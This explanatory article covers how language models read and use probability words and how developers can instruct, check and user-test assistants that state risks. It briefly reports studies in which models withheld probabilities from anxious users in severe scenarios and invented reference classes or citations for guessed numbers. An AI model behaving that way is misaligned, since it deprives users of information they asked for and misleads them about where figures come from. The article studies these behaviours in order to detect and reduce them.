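Language models learn probability words from text by intelligence analysts, climate scientists, doctors and everybody else, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to follow any one list. An early study by Catarina Belém and colleagues (2024) found that models gave the words broadly the same numbers as people do. But according to a summary by Petridis and colleagues, models gave the same word a higher number when it accompanied a statement they believed than one they disbelieved, and this effect was much larger than in people. If a user writes "my doctor says a relapse is unlikely", a model with this bias could let its own estimate of the chance of a relapse affect the number it assigns to the doctor's "unlikely".

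Petridis and colleagues removed that influence by testing the words alone. They asked 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to give each of 11 expressions a number from 0 to 100. They repeated each question ten times and compared the averages with Mosteller and Youtz's figures for people.

The models put the words in the same order as people did and agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most from people on "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. The models also disagreed most with each other on this word.

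For the other words, models tended to give somewhat higher numbers than people. Petridis and colleagues point out that a patient who reads "side effects are unlikely" may therefore assume a lower risk than the model had in mind. The evidence that the gap was larger for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" was weaker. The difference averaged about 2 percentage points, which could be chance, and was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers.

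The warning about side effects depends on a model choosing words the same way it reads them. A separate test checked this by giving each model a number, asking for a word, and then asking in a new conversation what number the word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5 was within 4.5 points of the original number and Claude Opus 4.5 was within 6.6. Four smaller models missed by more than 25 points, so answering 50 every time would have been more accurate. Developers can't assume that a small model will use these words consistently.

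Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but caused some strange errors. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b sometimes estimated the probability that the prompt's text would occur naturally, instead of judging what "almost certain" meant. In one case it answered 1%, which was a reasonable probability for the wrong event.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested the opposite direction, from numbers to words. They simulated a forecasting system's output, giving each case 100 probabilities scattered around a central value between 5% and 95%. Nine models described each case with one of the IPCC's seven likelihood terms and one of seven phrases ranging from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". The supposed subjects ranged from floods and cancer to restaurant recommendations.

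| GPT-5.4's result | Likelihood words | Uncertainty phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice when asked again (1 = always) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stronger wording for higher values (1 = perfect) | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| The same, with uncertainty measured by the spread of the probabilities | – | 0.57 |

The score in the second row measures whether a model uses the words in the right order and uses the whole list, not whether each word fits its official range. In a separate check against published ranges, including the IPCC's, GPT-5.4's likelihood words were off by 8 percentage points on average, while most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points.

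No model scored above 0.40 on the uncertainty phrases, and telling the models the exact central value and sample size didn't help. But the scoring was harsh because it ranked the cases by how much data each distribution supposedly represented, which is not quite the same as how widely the probabilities were scattered, so GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used the spread instead.

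The models also had little reason to use the whole list in these cases. By the study's formulas, the probabilities had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points in the most uncertain cases and less than 1 in the most certain. Somebody who knows that a risk is about 45%, give or take 7 points, is hardly "completely uncertain", yet a model lost marks for never using that phrase. A model could also have learned the official ranges for the likelihood words, but nobody has published an accepted scale for phrases like "considerably uncertain".

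Even so, 0.57 is far below 0.96, and the models chose a few moderate phrases almost regardless of the data. Users therefore have little reason to rely on an assistant's "fairly certain" unless its developer has defined the phrase and checked it. The models in both studies are older than the best ones available now, so the exact scores have probably changed.

### What a scale leaves open

A user might not have understood GPT-5.4's forecasts, despite its near-perfect score on likelihood words. The flood prompt was about "catastrophic floods occurring in a region next year". A model that answers "very unlikely" may have picked the right phrase for 5%, but the user still doesn't know which region the forecast covers or how bad a flood has to be to count as catastrophic.

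Kent's story has the same gap. The title of the 1951 estimate referred to an "invasion" of Yugoslavia, while its main conclusion referred to an "attack". A board member who counted any armed raid across the border could have put the odds at 80 to 20, and one who counted only a full invasion could have put them at 20 to 80, even if they agreed about what the Soviet bloc would do. Kent took the spread as disagreement about odds. Some of it surely was, but replacing "serious possibility" with "probable" would not have shown how much. He later urged analysts to isolate "exactly the thing that needs estimating", and his own example was more precise, giving the odds that Castro would try to shoot down a U-2 spy plane before November 1965.

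The IPCC's lists leave the same question open, as a finding from its 2007 report shows. The report called it very unlikely that the climate changes of at least the seven centuries before 1950 "were due to variability generated within the climate system alone". With the official range, "very unlikely" becomes "0–10% probability". A lay user could still read that as a percentage of several things:

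- the climate changes, with internal variability causing less than a tenth of them
- the years, with internal variability in charge for fewer than 70 of the 700
- scientists, with fewer than one in ten believing in this explanation
- runs of a climate model, with fewer than one in ten reproducing the changes

The first reading is especially tempting and could be badly wrong. The finding only makes it improbable that internal variability caused *all* the changes. It could have caused half of them and the finding would still be true. Printing "0–10%" in the sentence would not prevent this mistake and might encourage it, because percentages often describe shares.

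The sentence also doesn't tell readers where the probability came from. Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to base a likelihood on statistics, climate models or the views of experts. They say the likelihoods in the 2007 report rest on expert judgement and statistical analysis of observations or model results. There is no set of similar 700-year periods in which to count how often internal variability was enough, so the 10% has to be a degree of belief.

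A version for lay users could read:

"Average temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere rose and fell between about 1250 and 1950. Scientists judge that there is a less than 10% chance that the climate's own fluctuations, such as heat moving between the oceans and the air, caused all of these changes without any influence from volcanoes, the sun or people. They base this on comparing reconstructed temperatures with climate models. The figure doesn't mean that these fluctuations caused less than 10% of the changes."

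The rewriting required deciding what "climate changes" meant. The next sentence of the 2007 summary is about reconstructed temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere, so the phrase presumably referred to changes in those temperatures. An assistant that can't work out the target event from the source should say so instead of silently choosing one.

Replacing a number with a word doesn't solve the problem of an unstated reference class, as the Eugene study of rain forecasts showed. It can even make the omission harder to notice, because "unlikely" sounds like a complete answer, while a user who reads "30%" may wonder what it is 30% of.

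### A word, a number or both

Most of these reader studies compared a word alone with a word plus a numerical range. They give good reason to add a number to a word, but much less to add a word to a number that is already clear. The best choice depends on where the probability came from and what the user will do with it.

**An assistant that has a count or a calculation should give the number.** It can say "24 of the 200 deliveries in your file arrived late" without adding that late deliveries are "unlikely". That word would add only the assistant's opinion that 12% is low, and someone shipping medicines may disagree.

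**The assistant should give both a word and a number when the number is a rough estimate or the source used a word from an official list.** For an estimate, it should put the range next to the word and explain the basis, as in "Your permit is unlikely to arrive before 1 June. I'd put the chance at 10–30%, judging from the office's published waiting times." For an official finding, it should keep the original word and give that organisation's range, as in "The IPCC calls this 'likely', which in its reports means a probability of at least 66%." It shouldn't replace the word with a synonym such as "probable", which is not on the IPCC's list.

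**A word alone is enough when the number wouldn't change what the user does.** A cautious test is whether the user would act the same way at any probability people commonly read into the word. For "unlikely", that means anything from 5% to 50%. "Rain is unlikely during your walk" passes if the worst outcome is a wet coat. "A severe reaction is unlikely" fails, because many people would accept a 5% risk of one but refuse a 50% risk.

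If the assistant can't support even a rough range, it should follow Kent and use "possible" without an adjective. It should also say why it has no number and what the user can do: "It is possible that this supplement interacts with your medicine. I have no data on how often that happens, so ask a pharmacist before you take them together."

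## Instructing a model and checking its answers

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines for how their models should behave. Both include honesty about uncertainty, but they mostly cover how sure a model should sound. A developer whose assistant gives people probabilities needs a more specific instruction and has to check that the model follows it without making things up.

### What the developers' guidance covers

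OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized its Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. One value is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

The version from a year earlier had detailed rules on uncertainty. OpenAI (2025) told its models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when a mistake could cause serious harm. It ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By default, models were to use phrases such as "I think" and to avoid percentages for their own uncertainty unless the user or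 developer asked for them. For uncertain quantities, they were to use round numbers or ranges, such as "100-150 species" rather than "127 species" for extinctions in the last ice age.

Those rules don't cover what a probability refers to. The closest thing is an example about the population of Paraguay, where the approved answer gives the estimate's date and source. A probability needs a date and a source too, but unlike a population figure, it also needs a class of cases.

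The 2026 revision may have dropped the default against percentages, because it removed most of the detailed style guidance and a preference for "I think" over "70%" could easily count as style. However, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. Developers should check the current text before relying on the default. It never prevented a model from reporting a count such as "20 of every 100 people in the trial had nausea", which is a fact about the trial and not about the model's uncertainty. It did apply to the model's own forecasts, such as the café's 30% chance of survival, but a developer could override it by asking for numbers.

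Anthropic, which has written a constitution for its model Claude, wants Claude to meet "high standards of honesty". In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz lists "calibrated" among the qualities these standards include. A model can be honest and calibrated without naming a reference class, so a developer who wants the answer to include one should ask for it directly.

Models also don't follow all of the published guidance. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's own statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". When OpenAI tested compliance with an earlier version, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s, and newer models may do better. These scores cover the whole document, so they don't measure how well a model handles probabilities.

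### A draft instruction

A developer could add the following to an assistant's instructions:

> When you give the chance that something will happen:
>
> 1. State exactly what would count as the event, and by when.
> 2. Name the group of people or cases that the number describes. Use the group from your source, not "people like you".
> 3. State whether the number comes from a source, a calculation or your own estimate. For an estimate, write "I estimate" in the same sentence, use a round number and don't cite a source as if it contained that number.
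> 4. If you doubt the number, explain why in a separate sentence. Don't give a percentage for your own confidence.
> 5. If you have no source and can't narrow the chance to a range that would help the user decide, don't give a number. Explain what is missing and who might know. If the user asks for a number that you have, don't withhold it because the subject is serious or the user sounds worried.
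> 6. Use this full form when the number could change what the user does. Otherwise, write one short sentence.

**Event and time.** "Trouble with your knee" could mean anything from stiffness to a second operation. The model should settle on an event before it looks for a number, because otherwise it may adopt whatever event the first source measured. If the question is unclear but a wrong guess would do little harm, the model can answer and state its assumption. In an example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user asks about colleges in Rochester, and the model answers for Rochester, New York, and offers to cover another Rochester. An answer about side effects could similarly begin, "I've assumed you take the standard dose."

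Requiring the model to describe the group as its source does stops it from changing the description to fit the user while leaving the number unchanged. This doesn't help the model choose between several groups that all have data, so the developer may want to add the procedure given earlier for choosing a reference class.

"I estimate" identifies the model as the source of the number. It has to be in the same sentence as the number because users may not read a disclaimer further down. In the study of the American intelligence vocabulary, people gained little from definitions that they had to click or hover to see.

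**Doubt about the number.** The ban on confidence percentages is a default that a developer can remove after measuring the model's calibration on this kind of question.

**When to give no number.** A model should withhold a number because the evidence is poor, but other factors also seem to affect whether models do. Cerda-Mardini et al. describe a 2025 study by Jackson et al., who gave models numerical probabilities and recorded how often the models failed to put those probabilities into words. Models were less likely to explain the probability when the scenario was more severe or the user's wording was more anxious. A lack of data can't explain this, since the researchers supplied the numbers. Cerda-Mardini et al. conclude that models respond to emotional tone instead of the data, but they don't report the size of the effect.

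Some tact is reasonable. A person who asks how to manage the side effects of chemotherapy may not want to hear their chance of surviving five years, and the instruction doesn't require the model to volunteer it. But a frightened person who asks for that number should get the same one as a calm person. Otherwise, frightened people would be less likely to learn their chances, even though they most want to know.

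**Length.** This rule keeps the assistant from attaching a time window and a source to every remark about the weather.

### A scoring sheet

The sheet below has six questions, each worth 0 to 2 points. The two answers are for the 52-year-old man who asked how likely his new knee is to need replacing.

A weak answer would be, "Of 100 people like you, about 4 will have trouble with their new knee, according to a large British study. I'm 90% sure."

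*Good answer:* "About 35 of every 100 men who have a knee replaced at age 50–54 need another operation to replace all or part of the joint during their lifetime. The figure comes from a 2017 study of British patients by Bayliss and colleagues and is partly a projection, because their records cover only about 20 years. They had no data on implant types, so you could ask your surgeon about newer figures for yours."

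| Question | Full marks if | Weak | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the event checkable? | Two people with his medical records would agree on whether it happened | 0 | 2 |
| Is the class named? | A reader can tell who belongs to it | 0 | 2 |
| Does the cited source report that class? | The source gives this number for this group, or the answer says the number is an estimate | 0 | 2 |
| Is the time window stated? | It is clear when counting starts and stops | 0 | 2 |
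| Is the chance of the event kept apart from stated confidence? | No number could be taken for either | 1 | 2 |
| Is the length in proportion? | The answer has what the decision needs and little else | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 2 | 12 |

The weak answer takes its number from a real study, but uses the ten-year figure for all patients instead of the lifetime figure for men his age. "I'm 90% sure" gets one point because it is in its own sentence, although the man could take it to mean that his knee is 90% likely to be fine. The answer is also too short for someone deciding about surgery.

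The total score can be misleading. Suppose an assistant answers, "About 22 of every 100 men who get a ceramic knee at 50–54 need it replaced within 15 years, according to Bayliss and colleagues." This answer could score 10 out of 12, since it fails only the question about the source. But the study had no data on implants, so the assistant invented the group. The source question should therefore be pass or fail, and an answer that fails it should fail overall.

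The sheet also doesn't test whether the reference class was a good choice, so someone has to judge that separately. "About 4 of every 100 people who have a knee replaced at 50 or over need another operation within ten years" could get full marks, even though it is a poor basis for this man's decision.

A developer with thousands of answers will probably want a model to score them, and should first check the model's scores against people's. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-5's judgments with their own labels on 100 pairs of answers. GPT-5 correctly judged whether the two answers contradicted each other in 92% of pairs, though with so small a sample its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 85% to 96%. For the question about the source, the judge also needs the source itself. Otherwise it can assess only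 whether the citation looks plausible, and would accept a plausible invented one.

### Invented classes

The main danger of asking a model for a reference class is that it will make one up. A model that guesses a 20% risk can write "20 of every 100 people like you get this side effect", which sounds as if someone counted. "20% risk" alone is vague, but it doesn't imply a count. Instructing a model to state a reference class can therefore make its answers worse, unless the instruction also lets it say that it has none.

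A model can also give a real number for an invented group. If the man mentions that he cycles to work, the model might write "35 of every 100 active men in their early fifties". Adding "active" makes the sentence sound more personal, but it changes the reference class, because the 35 is for active and inactive men together. This error is harder to notice than an invented number, because anyone who searches the study for "35" will find it.

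Adding "I think" doesn't fix an invented reference class. The 2025 Model Spec gives a similar example about an MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that a computer calculates from a piece of text. If the model doesn't know the hash of "gremlin", it should say so and recommend a tool that can calculate it. Giving a wrong hash is a violation even if the model begins with "I believe". An invented class also has the right form, so a reader can't spot the mistake by looking at it. "I estimate that about 20 of every 100 adults would get nausea" is different, because the model is openly giving its own judgement.

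### Tracing the figure to its source

The most reliable check is to open the source. The checker should write down the event, group, time window and number as the source gives them before comparing them with the answer. Someone who starts from the answer is likely to search the source for the number, find it and stop, which is how the weak answer about the knee could pass. If the model calculated the figure, the checker should repeat the calculation.

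Asking a model for a source after it has answered is a poor substitute for getting one with the answer. The small models that Abbas and colleagues tested often attached citations to claims that came from memory, so a model may well cite a reputable page for a number it guessed. The checker should treat the number as an estimate until they have found it on the page.

### Changing one detail about the user

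A second check is to change one fact about the user and see whether the model's probability changes in line with the data. The knee study is a good test because its lifetime risks differ so much between groups.

| Change to "I'm a man of 52" | What should happen to "35 in 100" |
|---|---|
| Woman of 52 | Falls to about 20 |
| Man of 60 | Falls to about 15 |
| Man of 75 | Falls to about 5 |
| Adds the brand of his implant | Stays at 35, with a note that the study doesn't cover brands |
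| Gives a different first name | Stays at 35 |

A model that also gives 35 for the woman and the older men is probably repeating one figure without regard to its reference class. The row about the implant better tests whether the model invents figures. If the model lowers the risk to 28 because the brand is a good one, it is giving a number that isn't in the study. That number might even be closer to the truth, but the answer has to identify it as the model's estimate.

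Figures can also change by chance, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. The tester should first ask the original question about ten times. If the answers range from 30 to 40, a change from 35 to 33 after adding a detail is not evidence that the detail had an effect.

This check works only if the tester knows how the figure should change. If a medicine has one trial and no breakdown by age or sex, none of the tester's changes should alter the figure, unless the model has another source or labels its adjustment as an estimate.

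### Repeating the question in other words

The figure should also stay consistent when only the wording changes. If the man asks how likely his new knee is to last the rest of his life without another operation, the answer should be about 65 in 100. He could also ask for a percentage instead of a count. He could write that he is terrified of a second operation, which would test for the behaviour that Jackson and colleagues found.

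Small changes to a prompt can change a model's answers even when the question is the same. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for several estimates of the same probability. When the prompt also requested a weight for each estimate, the average error on problems with a known correct answer rose by 2.75 percentage points. Using those weights to average the estimates, instead of counting them equally, changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so the request for weights had changed the estimates themselves. A prompt that had the model work through the arithmetic in short steps brought the error close to zero, which is a good reason to have an assistant show its calculation.

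An error of 2.75 percentage points hardly matters for the knee, but it would matter for a risk of 1%. Some answers barely change when the model is asked for several estimates instead of one. In one example from the same paper, a model asked for one number put the chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club at 2%. When asked for five weighted estimates, it gave numbers that averaged 1.9%.

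If the figure changes a lot when the question is reworded, at least one of the answers is wrong. A figure that stays the same can also be wrong, because a model that has learned a false figure can repeat it consistently.

### Training a model to express its doubts

Eikema and colleagues used the consistency of a model's answers to train it to hedge. They took 10 answers to each of several thousand trivia questions and, for each answer, calculated the share of the other nine that did not contradict it. They used this share as the confidence and added a phrase to the answer to match. For example, if seven of the other nine did not contradict an answer, the confidence was 78% and the phrase was "quite likely". They then trained the model on these rewritten answers so that it would hedge by itself in a single reply.

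They scored models on whether the wording matched this consistency, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means that the two are unrelated. The results for OLMo2 13B, a small open model, were:

| Version of the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 0.52 |
| Prompt that asks it to express uncertainty | 0.58 |
| Trained, with the phrase added after the answer | 0.73 |
| Trained, with the phrase worked into the answer | 0.78 |

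The improvement also appeared on two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Asking for hedges in the prompt achieved much less than training did, so the draft instruction above may have only a limited effect. Today's large models follow instructions better than a model of this size, but developers should still measure how often the instruction works.

These hedges also have a reference class, which is the model's other answers to the same question. "Quite likely" means that about three-quarters of them agreed. If the model gives the same false figure for nausea ten times out of ten, the method will train it to call that figure certain. The researchers aim for wording that is faithful to the model's beliefs, and they treat whether those beliefs are correct as a separate matter. An assistant trained this way would convey its uncertainty more accurately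 for figures that vary between its answers, but it would still need a source for the figures it gives consistently.

The method can also produce odd sentences. The trained model, when asked who directed *Two of Us*, replied that the director was unlikely to be Bryan Elsley. This answer was faithful because the model often gave other names, but "I don't know" would be more useful to someone who wanted to know the director.

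### Who can check real answers

A 60-question test is a reasonable start, but even if none of the answers has an invented reference class, the true rate of invented classes could still be as high as 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 answers with no invented classes.

Test questions may also differ from what people ask, and outsiders can't easily see the real conversations. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors couldn't retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what the chatbot had told him. The paper adds that AI companies give researchers no technical access for collecting such conversations, and that the quality of health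 answers varies with the provider, the model and the phrasing of the question. It calls for independent researchers to have continuing access to the systems people use.

Measuring harm requires that access, but anyone can study missing denominators and time windows by putting a few hundred health questions to a chatbot, phrasing each one in several ways and scoring the answers against their sources. Only the company can do the same with real conversations. Its sample should include many from worried users and from people who left out their age or dose, since test questions tend to be calmly worded and complete.

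## Testing whether users understood

An answer can get full marks on the scoring sheet and still leave the man thinking that his new knee will hurt 35% of the time. To detect such misunderstandings, a developer needs a *comprehension test*, a task that shows what readers took a statement to mean rather than whether they liked or trusted it.

Asking users "Do you understand?" doesn't test whether they do. *Tool: Teach-Back*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, explains that patients often say yes when they don't understand, either because they wrongly think they do or are embarrassed.

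Satisfaction is no better a measure of understanding. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Aydin and colleagues with patients who needed coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Some got the usual explanation from a doctor, while others put their questions to GPT-3.0. The GPT-3.0 group understood the risks significantly better, but the two groups were about equally satisfied, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference.

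### Five ways to ask

The table shows how a tester could check what people make of "a 20% chance of nausea".

| Method | Example | What it detects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own words | "How would you explain this to a friend?" | Misreadings that nobody thought to list | Most people repeat the number |
| Multiple choice | "Is it 20% of patients, days or doses?" | How common each known misreading is | People guess or choose the easiest sentence |
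| Consequences | "Could someone take this for a year and never feel sick?" | People who think nausea is certain | People can be right without knowing the class |
| Teach-back | "I want to check that I explained this well. What will you tell your wife about it?" | One person's mistake, in time to correct it | It takes time, and somebody has to judge the reply |
| Decision with stakes | "Will you pay $1 for a ticket that pays $2 if this patient gets nausea?" | Whether a misreading changes what people do | People who understand equally well can choose differently |

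Open questions are most useful at the start of a project because they can turn up interpretations no researcher would have listed as an option, such as the Berlin woman's black clouds. But few people explain their interpretation. *Not as gloomy as we thought* reports that in one of Joslyn's rain experiments, only 23 of 169 answers dealt with which event was uncertain. An interviewer can follow up with "20% of what?", although this tells the person that there is something to count.

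Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem but create others. The 2019 rain study suggested that people are more likely to choose the correct answer when it is easy to read. A tester should therefore ask a few people to rate how easy each option is to understand, and rewrite any that are much easier or harder than the rest. One question is also not enough to classify a person, since 28% of people who chose a listed answer to both of the study's main questions switched interpretations between them.

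Guessing inflates the scores too. *The development and testing of a brief ('gist-based') supplementary colorectal cancer screening information leaflet* required at least 80% of participants to answer each of eight true-or-false statements correctly. If 60% of readers know an answer and the rest guess at random, about 80% will be right. With four options, about 73% would have to know the answer to reach the same score.

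People find questions about consequences easier than questions about reference classes. Asked "Could it stay dry all day?", someone who thinks a 30% forecast guarantees some rain will say no. But someone who thinks it means that 3 in 10 meteorologists expect rain will say yes, as will someone who understands the forecast. Asking "Why?" as well makes a lucky answer easier to spot. In *User test*, Kim Sherwood, who assesses leaflets at Sweden's medicines agency, advises against questions that people can answer with yes, no or "talk to your doctor".

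A decision reveals a misreading only if different readings lead to different choices. Taking an umbrella is a poor test because people who misread the forecast make nearly the same choice as those who don't. Betting on rain is a better test, since a person who thinks rain is certain would accept much worse odds than someone who read the forecast correctly.

### How Europe tests medicine leaflets

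European law has required drug companies to consult patients about their leaflets since 2005. Most do this through *user testing*, in which people read the leaflet and answer questions about it. The European Commission's guideline, which the Kosovo Medicines Agency (2025) has republished, describes one way to do this with 20 people:

1. Try the questions on three to six people.
2. Interview people one at a time for up to 45 minutes, usually with 12–15 questions. Ask them to find each piece of information and explain it in their own words.
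3. Revise the leaflet and test it on new people until a group of ten does well enough.
4. Test the final version on ten more.

On each question, at least 16 of the 20 must find the information, answer correctly and describe the right action. A good result on one question can't make up for a bad result on another. Sherwood explains that the pass mark is based on 90% of people finding the information and 90% of those understanding it, which means 81% do both.

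Several of the guideline's rules would also suit a test of AI answers. The tester writes down the correct answers in advance and words the questions differently from the leaflet, so that people can't succeed by matching phrases. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists can't take part, but the tester should try to include people who find written information difficult. *Performance-based readability testing of participant information for a Phase 3 IVF trial* adds that participants are usually potential users of a medicine, because current users may already know the answers. It also points out that the test assesses the information rather than the participants.

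Twenty people are enough to find a serious problem but not to measure understanding precisely. If only 70% of all readers would answer a question correctly, the leaflet has about a 24% chance of passing on that question. If 90% would answer each of 15 questions correctly and the errors are unrelated, the leaflet has only about a 52% chance of passing on all 15. Repeating the first round until ten people do well also gives a mediocre leaflet several chances to pass that round by chance, although testing the final ten people reduces this risk somewhat.

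A developer needs a larger, randomized comparison to know whether one wording is better than another. Knapp, Raynor and colleagues (2011), in *Can user testing of a clinical trial patient information sheet*, ran one on the information sheet for a leukaemia trial. They tested the sheet on potential participants, then randomly assigned people to the original or a version developed through user testing.

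### A test for the knee answer

In the following test, each participant reads that a 52-year-old man has just had a knee replaced and has asked an AI assistant how likely he is to need another operation. Each participant then sees one of two answers, chosen at random.

*Bare percentage:* "You have a 35% chance of needing another operation on your new knee during your lifetime."

*Class stated:* "Of men who have a knee replaced at 50–54, 35% need another operation on it during their lifetime."

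Both versions include the event, the time window and a percentage, so any difference in understanding should come from naming the class. The fuller sentence recommended earlier changes the percentage to a count and adds the ten-year figure. A developer could test it as a third version, but wouldn't know which change had helped.

Participants should be adults in their late forties to sixties who have never had a knee replaced and don't work in healthcare. They can look at the answer throughout, because this is not a test of memory.

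The decision comes first, before the other questions give anything away:

> You have a $2 bonus. You can keep it all, or spend $1 of it on a ticket that pays $2 if this man needs another operation. A computer will decide what happens to him, using the real rate.

At 35%, the ticket is worth 70 cents on average, so most people who understand the answer should keep their dollar. Someone who thinks another operation is certain will expect to double their dollar. A ticket works better than insurance because a cautious person might buy insurance at a bad price even if they understand the risk.

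Participants then answer three comprehension questions, with the options in random order. Each question also has a "Something else" option with space to write, and whoever marks those replies shouldn't know which version the participant saw.

| Question | Correct option | Wrong options and the misreadings they match |
|---|---|---|
| What does the 35% mean? | About a third of such patients have another operation. | The new knee hurts about a third of the time. *(share of time)*<br>About a third of the new joint wears out. *(share of the area)*<br>About a third of surgeons expect another operation. *(share of experts)* |
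| Which of these is true? | He may never need another operation. | He will need another operation, but nobody knows when. *(certain, with only the time in doubt)*<br>He will need another operation, but only on part of the joint. *(certain, with only the extent in doubt)* |
| How sure is the assistant that 35% is the right figure? | The answer doesn't say. | It is 35% sure. *(chance of the event taken for stated confidence)*<br>It is certain, because it has checked. *(a number taken as proof of checking)* |

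The question about size comes last because it names the reference class: "Of 1,000 men who have this operation at his age, about how many will need another one?" The answer is 350, and anything from 300 to 400 counts as correct. Someone who writes 35 has confused a percentage with a count. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach to study what visitors to the BBC's news website inferred from a story about mushrooms and memory problems. Some read that eating mushrooms was linked to a 50% lower risk, without being told what the risk was, and the researchers looked at what these readers thought the risk was.

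The scoring rule, which the developer should fix before collecting any data, has four parts:

- Score each question separately and don't calculate a total.
- Use the first comprehension question to compare the versions, since the class is what differs between them.
- Adopt the version with the class if it does significantly better on that question and not significantly worse on the others.
- Before release, require at least 80% correct answers on each comprehension question and on the question about size.

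The decision doesn't count towards the pass mark because someone who understands the risk might still enjoy a gamble. It can show whether users who understand better make different choices.

The 80% threshold comes from leaflets and may not be strict enough for an assistant. If 10,000 people read the same kind of answer, 2,000 could misunderstand it and the answer would still pass. The wrong options people choose suggest what to change. If many choose "nobody knows when", the developer could add that about 65% of these men never need another operation, then test the new wording on new people.

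### How many people the test needs

Suppose that naming the class raises the share of correct answers from 53% to 67%, as the easier wording appeared to do in the rain study. A test has 80% *power* if it would detect a real improvement of this size 80% of the time. The usual formula for the number of people per version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.53 × 0.47 + 0.67 × 0.33) / (0.67 − 0.53)² ≈ 188

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The two products measure how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the improvement. A slightly different standard formula gives 191, so about 190 people per version, or 380 in total, is a sensible target.

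The number of people needed rises quickly for smaller improvements. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% takes about 1,470 people per version. A developer with a small budget should therefore test a big change in wording, and shouldn't conclude from a test with 50 people per version that stating the reference class makes no difference.

The 53% and 67% come from questions about rain, so the first 20 or 30 answers to the knee questions may suggest different figures. If 90% of users already understand the percentage without a reference class, stating one can improve understanding only slightly.

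### People who find numbers difficult

An average comprehension score can obscure poor understanding among the people who most need a clear answer. If 85% of people who are good with numbers understand a sentence but only 45% of the others do, a sample with equal numbers of each will average 65%. The average will be even higher if most participants come from a well-educated online panel.

The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends ways to test whether consumers understand the labels on medicines sold without a prescription. According to Pharmacy Times, it focuses on recruiting people with different levels of health literacy. Health literacy is related to numeracy but not the same, since someone can read well and still struggle with percentages.

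Numeracy probably matters more for some of the knee questions than for others. When Gigerenzer and Galesic asked about the antidepressant, people with low numeracy were about as likely as others to read the percentage as a share of encounters. I therefore expect low numeracy to affect answers to the question about size most clearly. If so, simpler arithmetic might help with that question, but all users would still need to be told the reference class.

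Isaac Lipkus, Greg Samsa and Barbara Rimer published a widely used 11-question numeracy scale in 2001. Its questions include how many times a fair die will come up even in 1,000 rolls, and which of 1%, 5% and 10% is the largest risk. Each correct answer gets one point. Even in the mostly well-educated groups who first took it, 16–20% of people got the easiest questions about the size of a risk wrong. Later researchers validated the scale by showing that scores are related to how well people handle other information about risks.

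The Berlin Numeracy Test, which Edward Cokely and colleagues published in 2012, has only four questions and distinguishes better between educated people. It is less suitable here because many members of the public get few or no questions right, so it can't separate people who struggle a little from those who struggle a lot. Asking people how good they are with numbers is quicker and less unpleasant than a test, but it measures their opinion of their ability.

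The tester should choose the cut-off for low numeracy in advance and recruit until that group is large enough. Splitting a sample at its median doesn't work, because the lower half of an educated panel may still be quite good with numbers. Comparing the two versions within each group takes about 190 people per version per group, or 760 in total. Testing whether stating the reference class helps one group *more* than the other takes about 1,550 people in total, if stating it raises correct answers by 14 percentage points in one group and has no effect in the other.

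### Checks within a conversation

An assistant can't learn from a test before release whether a particular user has understood. Doctors and nurses check this with *teach-back*. They ask patients to explain the information in their own words, correct any mistake and ask again. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* recommends starting with a statement that focuses on how well the clinician communicated. An assistant could write, "I want to make sure I explained that clearly. If your wife asked what the 35% refers to, what would you tell her?"

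Chatbots rarely check whether users have understood them. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* asked several chatbots for the information that patients need before cancer surgery. The only attempt to check understanding was an offer from ChatGPT to help with what a pathology result meant.

The evidence that teach-back improves understanding is weaker than its popularity suggests. In 2020, *Teach-back: A systematic review of implementation and impacts* found it effective in 95% of studies, but most of the studies that tested learning did so immediately afterwards. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) reviewed only randomized trials, nine in all with 1,299 participants, and reached more cautious conclusions. The most consistent benefit was that parents measured doses of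 medicine more accurately. The evidence for this was of moderate certainty, and the evidence on knowledge was of low certainty.

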